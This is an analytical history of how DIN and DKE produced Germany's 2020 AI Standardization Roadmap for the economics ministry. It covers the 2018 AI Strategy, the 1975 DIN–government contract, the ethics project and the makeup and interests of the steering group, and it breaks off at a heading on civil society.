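# How Germany's first Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence came about, 2018–2020

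## German standards bodies and the AI Strategy of 2018

The *German Standardization Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) surveys the technical standards that existed for artificial intelligence (AI) at the time, identifies those still missing, and recommends next steps. DIN, Germany's national standards institute, and DKE, its counterpart for electrical engineering, electronics and information technology, drew up the roadmap with some 300 experts for the Federal Ministry for Economic Affairs and Energy (BMWi, now BMWE). They presented it on 30 November 2020 at the Digital Summit, the federal government's yearly conference on digital policy.

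The idea for the roadmap came from the national AI strategy that the government adopted in November 2018. The way Germany organizes standards work helps explain why the government turned to a private association.

### Standards, specifications and roadmaps

A standard sets out requirements for a product, service or process. The best-known German example defines the A series of paper sizes. It came out in 1922 as DIN 476 and is now called DIN EN ISO 216, whose prefixes show that the same text is a German, European and international standard. Use of the standard is voluntary. According to DIN's *A brief introduction to standards*, a standard becomes mandatory only where a contract, law or regulation refers to it.

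A law comes from a parliament and binds everyone it covers, including those who had no part in making it. Standards do not bind in this way, but in practice they can still carry legal weight. A firm that has followed the relevant standard can more easily show in a liability dispute that it worked properly. Some European standards also have a legal effect of their own. Once the EU lists such a standard in its Official Journal, it becomes a "harmonised standard", and a product built to it enjoys a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities take it to meet the legal requirements the standard covers. DKE's *Basics of Standardization* (2020) goes further and states that the manufacturer is free from culpability for accidents, but this is too strong because a presumption can be rebutted.

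DIN's *The German Standardization Strategy* treats standards as a means of deregulation but excludes from standardization matters that depend solely on political will. That limit is awkward for AI, because much of the argument is about discrimination and privacy. In the roadmap, DIN and DKE left it to society and politics to define what is ethical and limited the role of standards to helping put those values into practice.

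A specification serves much the same purpose as a standard but goes through a less extensive procedure. A small workshop writes DIN's version, the DIN SPEC, which needs neither full consensus nor the involvement of all interested groups and can be published within a few months. DIN checks that it does not contradict an existing standard, and a committee can later develop it into a full standard. DKE acknowledges that fewer people may accept and use a specification. In the roadmap, "specification" also covers technical reports, guidelines and the documents of industry consortia. These often deal with subjects that do not yet have a mature market, as was the case for much of AI in 2020.

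Under the rules of ISO and IEC, the two main international standards organisations, consensus requires the resolution of substantial objections. It does not necessarily require unanimity, according to the dictionary in Danish Standards' *About standards*. At DIN, anyone may propose a standard. The responsible committee then discusses whether it is needed, at which level the work should take place and whether the interested parties will pay for it. If the committee decides to go ahead, experts write a draft, which DIN puts online free of charge for comment. The committee has to discuss every objection with the person who made it, and DIN offers arbitration to protect minority interests. After publication, experts review the standard at least every five years.

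The procedure is open, but taking part costs money, and employers with money and a commercial interest can more easily spare the staff. As of November 2018, BMWi had not yet paid for anyone to attend a standards meeting on AI, according to *Erarbeitung einer KI-Strategie der Bundesregierung* (2018), the German Federal Government's reply to questions from the parliamentary group Die Linke.

A standardization roadmap comes before any of this drafting. It lists existing standards, standards in progress and gaps, and recommends what to do next. Germany had already used the format for electric mobility. *Die Deutsche Normungs-Roadmap Elektromobilität 2020*, from the national platform for electric mobility (NPE), gives an overview of completed, current and future standards work in that field. A roadmap sets no requirements for products, and its recommendations take effect only if standards committees,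 ministries or researchers act on them.

### DIN, DKE and the contract of 1975

DIN goes back to the Standardisation Committee of German Industry of 1917. For almost sixty years no formal rule determined which body was Germany's national standards organisation. This had become a practical problem by the 1960s, as recounted in *50th anniversary of the contract between DIN and the German government* (2025) by KAN, the German commission that represents occupational safety and health in standards work. Standards had become a tool for removing trade barriers in the European Economic Community and beyond, and Germany needed one body to represent it. Around that time, other countries nationalised their standards organisations or bound them by statute. The German government instead signed a contract with DIN, a private association, on 5 June 1975.

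Parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, describes the contract between the federal government and DIN in *Vertrag zwischen der Bundesrepublik Deutschland und dem Deutschen Institut für Normung* (2020). DIN promised to take account of the public interest, to write standards that laws can use to describe technical requirements, and to keep its procedures fair enough for economically weaker parties to take part. The government promised to recognise DIN as the competent standards organisation for Germany and as the national member of non-governmental international bodies. It also promised to use DIN standards in its own administration and purchasing, and to press other public buyers to do the same. The contract gave DIN no sovereign powers.

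Under its fourth clause, DIN must give priority to standards work in which the government claims a public interest, and the government may set a deadline after consulting DIN. Until the deadline passes, the government refrains from making its own rules on the matter, with exceptions for legislation and other public interests. If DIN is late, it has to report, and the government either extends the deadline or issues a rule itself. DIN must then adapt any conflicting standard to that rule. The clause seems well suited to a government that wants standards for a new technology, but as far as the research service could tell in October 2020, no government had ever used it. By then the work on the AI roadmap was nearly finished, so the roadmap was evidently commissioned in another way.

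The German Federal Government normally influences DIN through seats on its bodies and through funding. BMWi sits on DIN's finance committee and, with other ministries, on its presidium, which decides the principles of DIN's business and financial policy. Public project funds made up 11.8% of DIN's income in 2024, while DIN earned 61% itself, chiefly by selling standards, publications and services. When Die Linke asked about the price and availability of AI standards, the government replied that it had no influence because DIN is privately organised. That seems inconsistent with BMWi's place on the finance committee, although the ministry cannot simply order DIN to give its standards away.

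The promise to respect the public interest has affected how committees make decisions. KAN explains that when a German standards committee cannot reach consensus, it may not decide against the unanimous vote of any single stakeholder group. Occupational safety is its own group at DIN, so its representatives have a veto if they vote together. The contract is still in force, although either side could have ended it in any year since 1976.

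DKE is formally an external standards committee of DIN. VDE, the association of the electrical and information technologies, runs it and employs its staff, according to slides by DIN's head of government relations (Gabler, 2019, *KI-Normung und -Standardisierung auf nationaler, europäischer und internationaler Ebene*). Three members of DKE's steering committee come from federal ministries. AI software is used in cars, medical devices and factory machines, so it falls within the remit of both DIN and DKE.

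### From a German committee to an international standard

Almost 90% of the standards work at DIN and DKE is European or international. DIN represents Germany in the European Committee for Standardization (CEN) and the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). DKE does the same in the European Committee for Electrotechnical Standardization (CENELEC) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). All four work through national delegations. For each European or international committee that interests German parties, Germany has a "mirror committee", where experts agree on a national position in German and choose delegates to argue for it abroad.

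The voting rules at CEN and ISO limit what a single country can achieve. A final draft at CEN needs at least 71% of the weighted votes. At ISO it needs two thirds of the active members taking part, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. Once CEN has approved a standard, every CEN member must adopt it unchanged and withdraw any national standard that conflicts with it. ISO members are free to ignore an ISO standard, but according to DIN, CEN will take over an existing international standard on the same subject rather than write its own, which its members must then adopt. A purely German standard for AI might therefore not last long. DIN and DKE wrote in the roadmap that those who get their standards accepted internationally have a head start, and that China and the USA knew this.

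The international committee for AI is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. JTC 1, the joint committee of ISO and IEC for information technology, resolved to create the subcommittee SC 42 at a plenary meeting in Vladivostok in 2017. JTC 1 appointed an American, Wael William Diab, to chair it, and the American standards institute ANSI runs its secretariat. Germany's mirror committee, NA 043-01-42 AA, had 36 active experts in May 2019. They came from business, research, public authorities, consumer protection and occupational safety. A DIN working committee usually has fewer than 21 experts.

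Gabler lists twelve of these people as delegates to SC 42 itself, seventeen to its working group on basic concepts and ten to the one on trustworthiness, though some may have sat in several. Canada led the working group on basic concepts, the USA the one on big data, Ireland trustworthiness, Japan use cases and China computational approaches. Germany held neither the chair nor the secretariat of SC 42, but it led a joint group on what AI means for the governance of organisations.

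Most of the standards were still unfinished. In December 2020, just after the roadmap appeared, ISO counted six published standards under SC 42 and 22 in development. Even the standard for concepts and terminology, ISO/IEC 22989, was still a committee draft, with a German editor. In 2019 CEN and CENELEC had set up a temporary focus group on AI, led by the German bodies and France's AFNOR, to write a European roadmap. A country that settled its priorities early could still hope to shape the standards, which is the best practical argument for doing a national survey then.

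### The making of the AI Strategy

The strategy took about half a year from the first high-level meeting to adoption. On 29 May 2018 Chancellor Angela Merkel invited experts to a hearing. On 18 July the cabinet issued a key points paper, *Eckpunkte der Bundesregierung für eine Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), which also drew on the work of an earlier expert forum on autonomous systems. In it the government promised to produce a full strategy by the end of November and present it publicly at that year's Digital Summit in Nuremberg.

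BMWi, the Federal Ministry of Education and Research and the Federal Ministry of Labour and Social Affairs led the drafting. They consulted associations, organisations and institutions online and held six expert forums on particular fields. Members of Plattform Lernende Systeme, a network of AI experts that the research ministry had started in 2017, took part in both the consultation and the forums. The government looked at other countries' strategies but did not coordinate its own with any of them. When asked about the consultancy Roland Berger, the government referred to an earlier answer and added that it had involved no further private contractors.

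The government adopted the strategy on 15 November 2018. It concentrated on "weak" AI, meaning systems that solve specific problems, and left aside machines with the full range of human abilities. The German Federal Government's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2018) has three main aims, all of equal rank:

- to make Germany and Europe a leading centre for AI and so safeguard Germany's competitiveness
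- to develop and use AI responsibly and for the good of society
- to integrate AI into society in ethical, legal, cultural and institutional terms, through public dialogue and active policy

According to the government, the comments it received were broadly in line with the goals of the July paper. The November list of goals added sustainable development and the diversity of culture and the media, but omitted the July wording on making AI systems verifiable and preventing impermissible discrimination. Both versions included the ambition to make "AI made in Germany" a quality mark recognized worldwide. Such a mark needs testable criteria, and two years later DIN and DKE still found reliable criteria and test procedures for AI lacking.

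The measures fall into twelve fields of action:

1. research in Germany and Europe
2. innovation competitions and European innovation clusters
3. transfer to business, especially to small and medium-sized firms
4. new businesses
5. the world of work and the labour market
6. training and the recruitment of experts
7. AI in public administration
8. access to data and its use
9. the regulatory framework
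10. standards
11. national and international networking
12. dialogue with society and further development of policy

The 2019 federal budget allocated €500 million to the strategy for 2019 and the following years, and the government intended to spend about €3 billion by 2025. It expected business, research and the federal states to at least double the total. In 2020 it raised its own share to €5 billion as part of an economic stimulus package. The money was mainly for research, transfer, social dialogue, qualification and data availability.

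Standards were a small part of the AI Strategy. Its two-page summary lists commitments to at least 100 new professorships, a network of at least twelve research centres and application hubs, and 50 flagship applications for the environment and the climate. The summary has no entry for standards, and the promise of a roadmap with DIN appears later in the strategy, under field of action 10.

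## From a line in the strategy to a commission for DIN and DKE

### Field of action 10 in July and November

The roadmap was a late addition to the German Federal Government's plans for AI standards. In its key points paper of July 2018, the government listed two options under the heading "Setting standards" and promised only to examine them with experts from research and business. In the full strategy, adopted that November, the section had grown to about a page and included the roadmap.

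| Subject | July 2018 | November 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| European interests in international standards bodies | Option: an initiative to represent them jointly and more strongly | Promise to launch such an initiative with business, research and standards organisations |
| Open international standards | Option: more work on them | No separate measure |
| Standardization roadmap | Nothing | Promise to develop one with DIN; a European roadmap "would also make sense" |
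| Existing standards | Nothing | The roadmap is to require a check of whether they are "AI-compatible" |
| Machine-readable standards | Nothing | "Of fundamental importance", above all for self-learning systems |
| Terminology and classification | Nothing | Support for standard terms and for classes of automation, self-learning ability and risk |
| Ethics | Nothing in this section | "Special attention" to ethics in autonomous machinery and vehicles |
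| Experts from small firms and start-ups | Nothing | The government is looking at paying for them to take part in international work |
| Health care | Nothing | The possibility of binding standards |

The government firmly promised two things in November, the roadmap and the European initiative. On most other points, it said only that it would advocate for something, pay attention to it or look into it. The roadmap was the only promise with a single named partner and a finished document at the end, so anyone could later check whether the government had kept it. But the government gave it no deadline, budget or lead ministry.

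The strategy does not define "AI-compatible". The concern is probably that many safety standards assume a machine will keep behaving as it did when it passed its test, which may not be true of a system that keeps learning after it is sold. Machine-readable standards are a separate idea, in which software could process the requirements directly without an engineer interpreting the text first.

### Who asked for a roadmap

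The public record does not show who proposed the roadmap between July and November. Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, commented on the July paper on 25 September. Bitkom (2018) drew on about 65 experts and devoted a chapter to standards, but did not ask for a roadmap.

Bitkom thought the important work was already under way in the international AI committee SC 42 and in an ethics initiative of the engineers' association IEEE. It wanted the government to support these bodies and keep AI standards from proliferating elsewhere. Other committees should follow SC 42 when they brought AI into their own fields. Bitkom also wanted the government to encourage coordination with standards work on cloud computing, the internet of things and particular industries. This proposal comes closest to a roadmap, since a survey of existing standards is one way to coordinate them, but Bitkom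 did not suggest a survey. It said Germany had a leading role in AI standards at ISO, which somewhat overstated the country's position, since Americans ran SC 42.

Bitkom's statement seems to have influenced the strategy in other places. It warned that a European initiative could not mean coordinated lobbying, because ISO's membership structure ruled that out. In November the government added that it did not intend to "blockvote", which it called impermissible. The match is closer in the neighbouring section on regulation. Bitkom had asked for all parties, "including industry", to help develop methods for checking algorithmic decisions, and the strategy contains nearly the same sentence. If the drafters had Bitkom's text when they wrote the strategy, the idea of a roadmap probably came from somewhere else.

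DIN is the obvious candidate. Its BMWi-funded project with DKE on the ethics of AI officially began in November 2018, the same month the government adopted the strategy. Such projects must be applied for and approved before they start, so the ministry and the two standards bodies had presumably been discussing AI for some time. This evidence is only circumstantial, and no consultation statement by DIN, DKE or VDE appears to be public.

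The Greens asked the government who had advised it on the strategy. The government's reply, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schwerpunkte und stringente Umsetzung der Strategie Künstliche Intelligenz der Bundesregierung* (2019), names no organisations and otherwise refers to an earlier answer. That October, members of parliament returned to the subject in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Einflussnahme von Interessenvertreterinnen und Interessenvertretern auf die Umsetzung der KI-Strategie* (2019), arguing that the government should disclose, without being asked, which outside demands its plans for carrying out the strategy were based on.

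### The case for state involvement

Both versions of field of action 10 open with the same sentence: "Those who set the standards determine the market." In November the government continued the argument roughly as follows:

1. Global standards lower technical barriers and open up markets, which makes businesses more competitive.
2. Standards improve quality and security and allow products to work together, so they are the basis for public confidence in technology.
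3. Standards help to keep regulation adequate and flexible.
4. The government is responsible for the national regulatory framework and should therefore promote standards work by DIN and DKE at national, European and international level.

The opening sentence is the weakest part, because the government gave no example and ISO's voting rules don't let any single country set a standard. A milder and more plausible claim is that firms that help write a standard know early what it will require and can design their products accordingly.

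That head start is also open to objection. In a parliamentary question about construction standards, members of the Bundestag asked whether it distorted competition, and noted that a German standardization roadmap openly advertised it. In the same exchange, the government said that firms outside the process benefit too, because standards spread technical knowledge. That is a fair point, but foreign competitors can read an international standard as easily as German firms can, so this shared benefit does not help Germany win markets. That part of the case depends on the head start.

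Regulation gives the state a better reason to take an interest in standards. The federal government's page *AI standardisation* explains that EU product legislation sets only the essential requirements. The European standards organisations supply the technical details at the request of the European Commission. A government that relies on this method needs good standards. In 2018 the EU had no AI law yet, and the strategy mentions this link between regulation and standards in a single sentence.

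The government also wrote that developing standards "is primarily up to the private sector, not the state". It concluded that business representatives should take a more active part in standards bodies. If setting standards decides who wins the market, firms should already have strong reason to take part, and it is not obvious why the state should have to urge them to or consider paying for their participation.

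One answer is that small firms find it harder to spare staff for meetings abroad. The government made this argument itself and compared the funding it had in mind to its support for young companies at trade fairs. State funding for the roadmap needs a different justification, which the strategy does not give. A survey of gaps is useful to everyone in the field, so no single firm has much reason to pay for it. By that reasoning, the state can fund the survey and still leave industry to write the standards. Binding standards in health care are harder to reconcile with the principle, because the state would be imposing requirements.

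The opposition's main complaint was that the strategy was vague. The Greens said it lacked clear priorities, target dates and indicators, and a year later the liberal FDP still found its goals too vague, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Ein Jahr Strategie zu Künstlicher Intelligenz*. The promise of a roadmap was also vague. In February 2019 the government gave the Bundestag a list of more than twenty measures already under way. The list did not include standards, even though the ethics project had officially been running for three months.

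### The project on ethics

In field of action 10, the government listed "ethical standards" among the important questions for standards work. This also raised the question of whether technical committees should deal with ethics at all, since their members have no democratic mandate to settle moral disputes and many work for companies with an interest in the result.

When DIN announced the roadmap, Christoph Winterhalter, the chairman of its executive board, said, "It's not standardization's job to decide what is ethical," but added that technical standards could help to uphold ethical values. Elsewhere in the announcement, DIN went further, writing that standards provide a framework one could almost see as a "moral compass" and that it wanted to make European values the global benchmark.

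The ethics project was the first practical test of Winterhalter's distinction. It dealt with AI in autonomous machines and vehicles, which the government had singled out in the strategy. On its project page, *Standardization Roadmap on Ethical Aspects of AI*, DIN asked how to include ethical rules in technical requirements and how to verify compliance. It also asked what standards should require when a partly autonomous system hands responsibility back to a person.

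Public work began with an event in Berlin on 3 April 2019. According to DIN's agenda, *Ethikaspekte in der Normung und Standardisierung für KI in autonomen Maschinen* (2019), BMWi welcomed the participants, and DIN and DKE introduced the project. The two invited speakers were Markus Reigl, head of technical regulation and standardization at Siemens, and Wolfgang M. Schröder, of the institute for systematic theology at the University of Würzburg. In the afternoon the participants split into working groups, whose results were to serve as the basis for a roadmap.

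DIN and DKE published the result as a white paper, *Ethik und Künstliche Intelligenz*. The project team first collected existing ethics guidelines from politics, research and business and extracted the demands they made of AI. It grouped similar demands and kept only those that technical standards could already address directly. The team dropped respect for the rule of law, for example, because it thought legislators should first spell out what that requires. Experts discussed the remaining list at a workshop in July 2019. DIN and DKE then put the interim texts online for comment and went through the comments at a final workshop in January 2020.

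Ten attributes were left:

- human autonomy
- data protection
- explainability
- reproducibility
- robustness
- traceability
- safety and security
- disclosure of whether one is dealing with a human or an AI
- intelligible communication between human and machine
- verifiability

The ten attributes do not include fairness or non-discrimination, although DIN and DKE mention in their introduction cases in which the use of AI had led to discrimination by sex or skin colour. Some of the attributes, such as explainability, may help to uncover discrimination, but the omission shows a weakness in the method. A team that starts with what standards can already handle will tend to leave out the requirements that are hardest to measure, and these may matter most to the people affected.

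DIN and DKE acknowledged that people write standards by consensus and that a standard can in this sense rest on a morality, but they denied that they aimed to support particular culturally rooted views or a canon of values. They wrote that judging whether an AI system behaves ethically requires a social and political consensus, and they later set the same limit in the roadmap. Their position is a stricter version of Winterhalter's. It is hard to reconcile with DIN's ambition for European values, or with the government's wish to enforce those values better at global level, unless politicians first decide what the values require of a machine.

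The participants were also unevenly spread across sectors. Of the 77 experts, 33% came from business, 32% from research and 16% from the public sector. Consumer protection and occupational safety each had 3%, or about two people, and the trade unions had 1%, or about one. Such a group could sensibly discuss how to test a vehicle, but it could hardly stand in for the wider consensus that DIN and DKE said was necessary.

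The project ended in April 2020 with eight recommendations for future standards work. DIN had described it as an important part of the larger roadmap, and its results were to go to the roadmap's working group on ethics and responsible AI. This gave the group a review of the guidelines to start from, but the review focused on vehicles and machines rather than on areas such as lending and recruitment, where discrimination is an obvious risk.

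### DIN's announcement and the arrival of DKE

DIN's announcement of the larger roadmap is undated, but its position in the numbering of DIN's web pages suggests that it appeared between April and August 2019. The content fits those dates, since DIN wrote that it was just beginning to draft the roadmap and mentioned neither a steering group nor an opening event. A later release, DIN's *Setting the course for the AI roadmap*, names the members of the steering group and gives 16 October 2019 as the date of the kick-off and the 2020 Digital Summit as the target for publication. DIN therefore announced the roadmap at least five months, and perhaps as many as nine, after the strategy was adopted.

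People from business, science, government and civil society were to write the roadmap, with DIN as a "neutral platform". Winterhalter appealed to them in terms close to the government's, saying that "whoever wants to shape the market must define the standards" and that if Germany did not, others would. DIN's claim to neutrality can only apply to the content of the standards. It had an interest in people taking part in standards work, since such work is its purpose and standards are one of the things it sells.

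DKE joined the roadmap project without any public explanation. In its strategy, the government had mentioned both bodies when describing the national standards organisations, but it promised to develop the roadmap with DIN alone. DIN's announcement also presented the roadmap as its own project and mentioned DKE only as a partner in the ethics project. By the opening event this had changed, and both organisations issued that day's press release, *Künstliche Intelligenz braucht Normen und Standards* (2019).

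Formally this was a small step, because DKE is a committee of DIN. It also made practical sense, since the two were already working together on ethics and a survey of AI standards without the electrical industry would have had an odd gap.

### The form of the commission and the money

The English edition of the finished roadmap, *German Standardization Roadmap* (2021), states that DIN and DKE launched the work "on behalf of" BMWi. Earlier descriptions suggested a looser link to the ministry. DIN's announcement presented the roadmap as a step to implement the AI strategy and mentioned BMWi only as the sponsor of the ethics project. In the press release of October 2019, DIN and DKE called the roadmap a building block of the government's strategy and wrote that they were discussing the subject with the ministry.

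No contract, grant decision or formal request for the roadmap appears to be public, so the legal form of the commission is unknown. The government apparently did not use the priority clause of the 1975 contract, so the commission was presumably either an ordinary contract for services or a grant. Under a contract, the ministry would have bought a defined result, while under a grant it would have supported a project that DIN and DKE ran themselves. The phrase "on behalf of" sounds more like a contract, but the ethics project suggests a grant.

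In the agenda of April 2019, DIN acknowledged that the money for that project came from BMWi's funding for standardization "by decision of the German Bundestag". This is the usual wording for a federal grant and means that Parliament had approved the budget from which the ministry paid. It does not imply that Parliament voted on the project itself. DIN did not state the amount.

The extra money for the AI Strategy cannot have paid for the start of the ethics project. The government told the Deutscher Bundestag in February 2019 that these funds, €50 million for 2019 and authority to commit another €450 million, were still frozen until the ministries agreed on an overall plan for them. BMWi also had €29.9 million for AI in its own 2019 budget, under two headings, with no separate figure for standards. The larger roadmap may have drawn on the same standardization funding as the ethics project,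 or on the AI money once the ministries had released it. The published documents do not include the roadmap's cost.

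## The steering group and its links to Plattform Lernende Systeme and DFKI

BMWi and DIN founded the 18-member steering group on 1 August 2019, eleven weeks before the public opening event. Its head was Wolfgang Wahlster, a computer scientist who had led the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) until that February. BMWi's representative was Stefan Schnorr, its head of digital and innovation policy, who called standards an essential part of the AI Strategy and added, "This is why we initiated the Roadmap."

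Filiz Elmas, DIN's head of business development for AI, coordinated the project and was the contact for anyone who wanted to take part. Wahlster and DIN's chairman, Christoph Winterhalter, singled her out for praise in the roadmap's foreword.

DIN announced that the steering group would meet regularly, structure the roadmap and set the content and strategic direction of the expert groups. A diagram in Elmas (2021), *Die Weichen stellen für Künstliche Intelligenz*, shows the steering group directing the seven working groups, which reported back to it. The steering group's members did not have to write the chapters, but they had a say in the structure at the start and adopted the final recommendations at the end.

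In DIN's *Artificial intelligence requires standards and specifications* (2019), Wahlster said he expected the roadmap to list existing AI standards and identify where new ones were needed "according to the level of urgency". The finished roadmap listed more than 70 such needs. Ranking them took longer, and in early 2021 DIN was still asking experts at six workshops how urgent they were.

### Members in 2019 and 2020

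DIN published a list of members when the group began, and DIN and DKE printed another in the finished roadmap. The table includes Wahlster under research, although both lists give Plattform Lernende Systeme as his affiliation.

| Kind of member | August 2019 | November 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 4: Bosch, IBM, neurocat, Siemens | 5: the same four and Microsoft |
| Associations | 5: BITMi (small and medium-sized IT firms), DIHK (chambers of commerce), eco (internet industry), KI Bundesverband (AI firms), TÜV association (testing companies) | 5: Bitkom in, BITMi out |
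| Federal ministries | 2: economic affairs, labour | 3: the same two and research |
| Parliament | 1 | 1 |
| Research | 4: DFKI, Fraunhofer, Technical University of Munich, Wahlster | 4: the same |
| Think tank | 1: Stiftung Neue Verantwortung | 1: the same |
| DIN | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 18 | 20 |

Companies and business associations held exactly half the seats on both lists. DIN and DKE printed the second list without explaining or dating the changes.

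The loss of BITMi is the hardest to reconcile with the roadmap, in which DIN and DKE promised small firms the chance to work on the future of AI "on an equal footing" with large corporations. Small firms still had some representation, since the start-up neurocat kept its seat and DIHK, KI Bundesverband and Bitkom all have small firms among their members. But the group no longer included the one association specifically for small and medium-sized IT companies, and Microsoft had joined. Bitkom now helped to steer the roadmap, although it had not asked for one when it commented on the government's plans in 2018.

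The research ministry probably joined because it had led the drafting of the AI Strategy together with the economics and labour ministries. Ina Schieferdecker represented it, and her arrival meant that all three ministries had a seat in the group.

IBM replaced Matthias Hartmann in the steering group with Wolfgang Hildesheim, who also co-headed the working group on basic topics and so reported to a group he sat on. Microsoft and Fraunhofer each had one person in the steering group and another heading a working group. Such overlaps save time and keep both levels informed, but they also make the steering group a weaker check on the drafts.

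Andreas Steier of the governing CDU was parliament's only representative in the steering group. He was a mechanical engineer who had developed sensors before his election, and he spoke for his parliamentary group on AI, according to a notice on his website (Steier 2019). The Greens and the FDP, which had complained that the strategy was vague, had no representatives in the steering group.

By November 2020 the steering group also had two permanent guests, Gerhard Schabhüser from the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and Johannes Winter from Plattform Lernende Systeme.

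No member was listed as representing DKE, even though it was joint author of the roadmap. Dieter Wegener was the member most likely to speak for it, but both lists give him as the member for Siemens, so a reader of the roadmap would have taken him for a company representative. He had been vice chair of DKE's steering committee since 2015, according to *Dieter Wegener*, a speaker profile from the Federation of German Industries (BDI). When a new group took over in 2021, DIN listed him as the member for DKE.

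### Wolfgang Wahlster and DFKI

DIN did not say in its announcement why Wahlster was made chair, but his record at DFKI had clearly given him the reputation for the job. He had promoted the founding of DFKI in the 1980s, and Vicomtech's *Wolfgang Wahlster*, a profile by a research centre he advises, describes him as one of its founding scientific directors. He then ran DFKI for 22 years. He gave up his professorship at Saarland University at the end of 2018 and the top post at DFKI on 1 February 2019, and stayed on as Chief Executive Advisor, as DFKI (2019) announced. He became chair of the steering group six months later, when he presumably had more time for the work.

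Jana Koehler succeeded him at the university and DFKI, and represented DFKI in the steering group. She had practical experience of standards, having co-written BPMN 2.0, a widely used notation for business processes. DFKI's former and current heads thus held two of the four research seats.

Wahlster's stated affiliation varied between documents. In August 2019 DIN introduced him as DFKI's advisor in the text of its announcement and as a member of the steering committee of Plattform Lernende Systeme in the list below it. In October DIN mentioned the platform and called him a "leading German AI research scientist", but did not mention DFKI. He signed the foreword to the roadmap for DFKI. The platform's membership list in acatech's *Lernende Systeme* puts him on its steering committee for DFKI, so the platform's representative at DIN was himself from DFKI. The descriptions were all accurate,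 but together they make the steering group look slightly broader than it was.

DFKI is a limited company founded in 1988 that describes itself as a public-private partnership. The federal government and the states of Rhineland-Palatinate and Saarland began investing in AI research in the 1980s. Wahlster (2021), in *The German AI Standardization Roadmap*, put DFKI's project budget for 2020 at €220 million, a quarter of it from industry. The company had more than 1,100 employees and 394 projects under way.

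An institute like DFKI has an interest in what a roadmap recommends. In the same slides, Wahlster named TÜV, BSI, Fraunhofer and DFKI as examples of future centres for certifying AI. All four had a member or a permanent guest in the steering group. Of the roadmap's five main recommendations, only the one for a national programme to test and certify AI systems is marked "highest priority".

Organisations that could expect work from the programme helped to adopt the recommendation for it, and a few more members with nothing to gain would have made the priority more convincing. This does not make it a bad recommendation, because reliable test procedures were missing and it would have been strange to plan such a programme without the organisations that know most about testing. The slides date from June 2021, so they do not prove that anyone had these centres in mind a year earlier.

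### Plattform Lernende Systeme

According to Plattform Lernende Systeme's progress report *Künstliche Intelligenz zum Nutzen der Gesellschaft gestalten* (2020), the Federal Ministry of Education and Research (BMBF) started the platform as a project in 2017. The report attributes the idea to acatech, Germany's national academy of science and engineering, and to the expert forum on autonomous systems, whose work the government also used for its key points paper of July 2018. Wahlster belonged to the steering committee from the start, as head of DFKI, according to the platform's *Innovation boost through artificial intelligence*.

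About 200 experts from research, business and civil society belonged to the platform, and a project office at acatech coordinated their work. The research minister and acatech's president co-chaired the platform's steering committee, and the ministry appointed its members from science and industry. The platform was therefore closer to an advisory network of the ministry than to an independent association. Once BMBF had joined the roadmap's steering group, that group included the platform's sponsor, one of the platform's steering committee members and its permanent guest.

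The platform and the roadmap each had seven working groups. DIN and DKE wrote that five of the platform's groups showed parallels to the roadmap's topics, but did not name them. The closest matches are as follows.

| Working group of the platform | Closest working group of the roadmap |
|---|---|
| Technologies and data science | Basic topics |
| Work, skills and human-machine interaction | Industrial automation, in part |
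| IT security, privacy, law and ethics | Ethics; IT security |
| Business models | None |
| Mobility | Mobility and logistics |
| Medicine and care | AI in medicine |
| Environments hostile to life | None |

Four of the matches are obvious and the fifth is looser. They are weak evidence of influence, because almost anyone dividing up AI in Germany in 2019 would have chosen cars, hospitals and IT security. It is more interesting that the roadmap had no working group on work and skills, although the platform had one and the AI Strategy included the world of work as a field of action.

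### Contact and influence

DIN planned for regular contact with the platform. Its diagram of AI standards work shows "exchange" and "needs assessment" between the roadmap's groups, DIN's own AI committee and two outside networks, Plattform Lernende Systeme and Plattform Industrie 4.0, which deals with digital manufacturing. The diagram gives the two networks the same position, so it shows no special access for the AI platform, although that platform had the chair and a permanent guest in the steering group.

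The descriptions of the two steering bodies also share some wording. *Strengthening the resilience of our economy and society* (2020), acatech's report on a May meeting of the platform's steering committee, says that the members "represent important topics, disciplines, industries and companies of different sizes". DIN and DKE used the same phrase for the roadmap's steering group six months later, and the committee and the group were both in charge of "content and strategic orientation". Someone probably copied one description from the other, or both from an earlier text. According to acatech, the research ministry had appointed the platform's committee, but DIN and DKE did not say who had picked the members of theirs.

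A borrowed description doesn't show influence on the recommendations, though. The best case for that influence concerns certification. In April 2020, while the roadmap's working groups were drafting, the platform published a paper on certifying AI. According to University of Tübingen's *Certification of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Maximilian Poretschkin of the Fraunhofer institute IAIS was one of the paper's six authors. He also co-headed the roadmap's working group on certification. In May the platform's steering committee concluded that certified AI could become an important advantage over providers from the USA or China. In November DIN and DKE wrote that a national programme could give Germany the world's first certification scheme for AI.

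The timing fits, and one person worked on both texts. But Stefan Wrobel, the director of Poretschkin's institute, also co-wrote the platform's paper, and the institute had its own seat in the steering group. Fraunhofer could have brought the same idea to both the platform and the steering group. The TÜV association, whose members test products, hardly needed the platform to suggest certification either. Settling the question would require drafts or minutes, or at least a passage in the roadmap that closely follows the platform's paper.

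Wahlster's personal influence is easier to see. In the introduction, DIN and DKE divided the history of AI into four phases, with "hybrid" systems, which combine machine learning with explicitly represented knowledge, at the top. They also used machine translation to explain how rules could depend on risk, setting thresholds of 35, 40 and 45 on a quality score called BLEU for different uses. Both the phases and the thresholds appear in Wahlster's 2021 slides. He could have taken them from the roadmap, since he was one of its two publishers. But DIN and DKE also mentioned a translation system developed in Saarbrücken in the 1970s, which looks like Wahlster's choice, since he had spent his career there.

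Ranking hybrid systems highest meant taking a side in an ongoing scientific dispute. The ranking also fits poorly with the translation example, in which DIN and DKE acknowledged that purely symbolic methods had fallen behind and neural methods had become the most widespread. It probably had little effect, because none of the five recommendations depends on it.

A more practical problem with the BLEU thresholds is that a translation score depends on the texts in the test. Beining (2020) pointed out in *Vertrauenswürdige KI durch Standards?* that the quality of an AI system can only be measured on a particular set of data. A system that recognises the edge of the road very reliably in sunshine may fail completely in rain. DIN and DKE conceded a different limit, that BLEU cannot distinguish a harmless slip from a misplaced "not" that reverses the meaning of a sentence.

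### The claim to represent civil society

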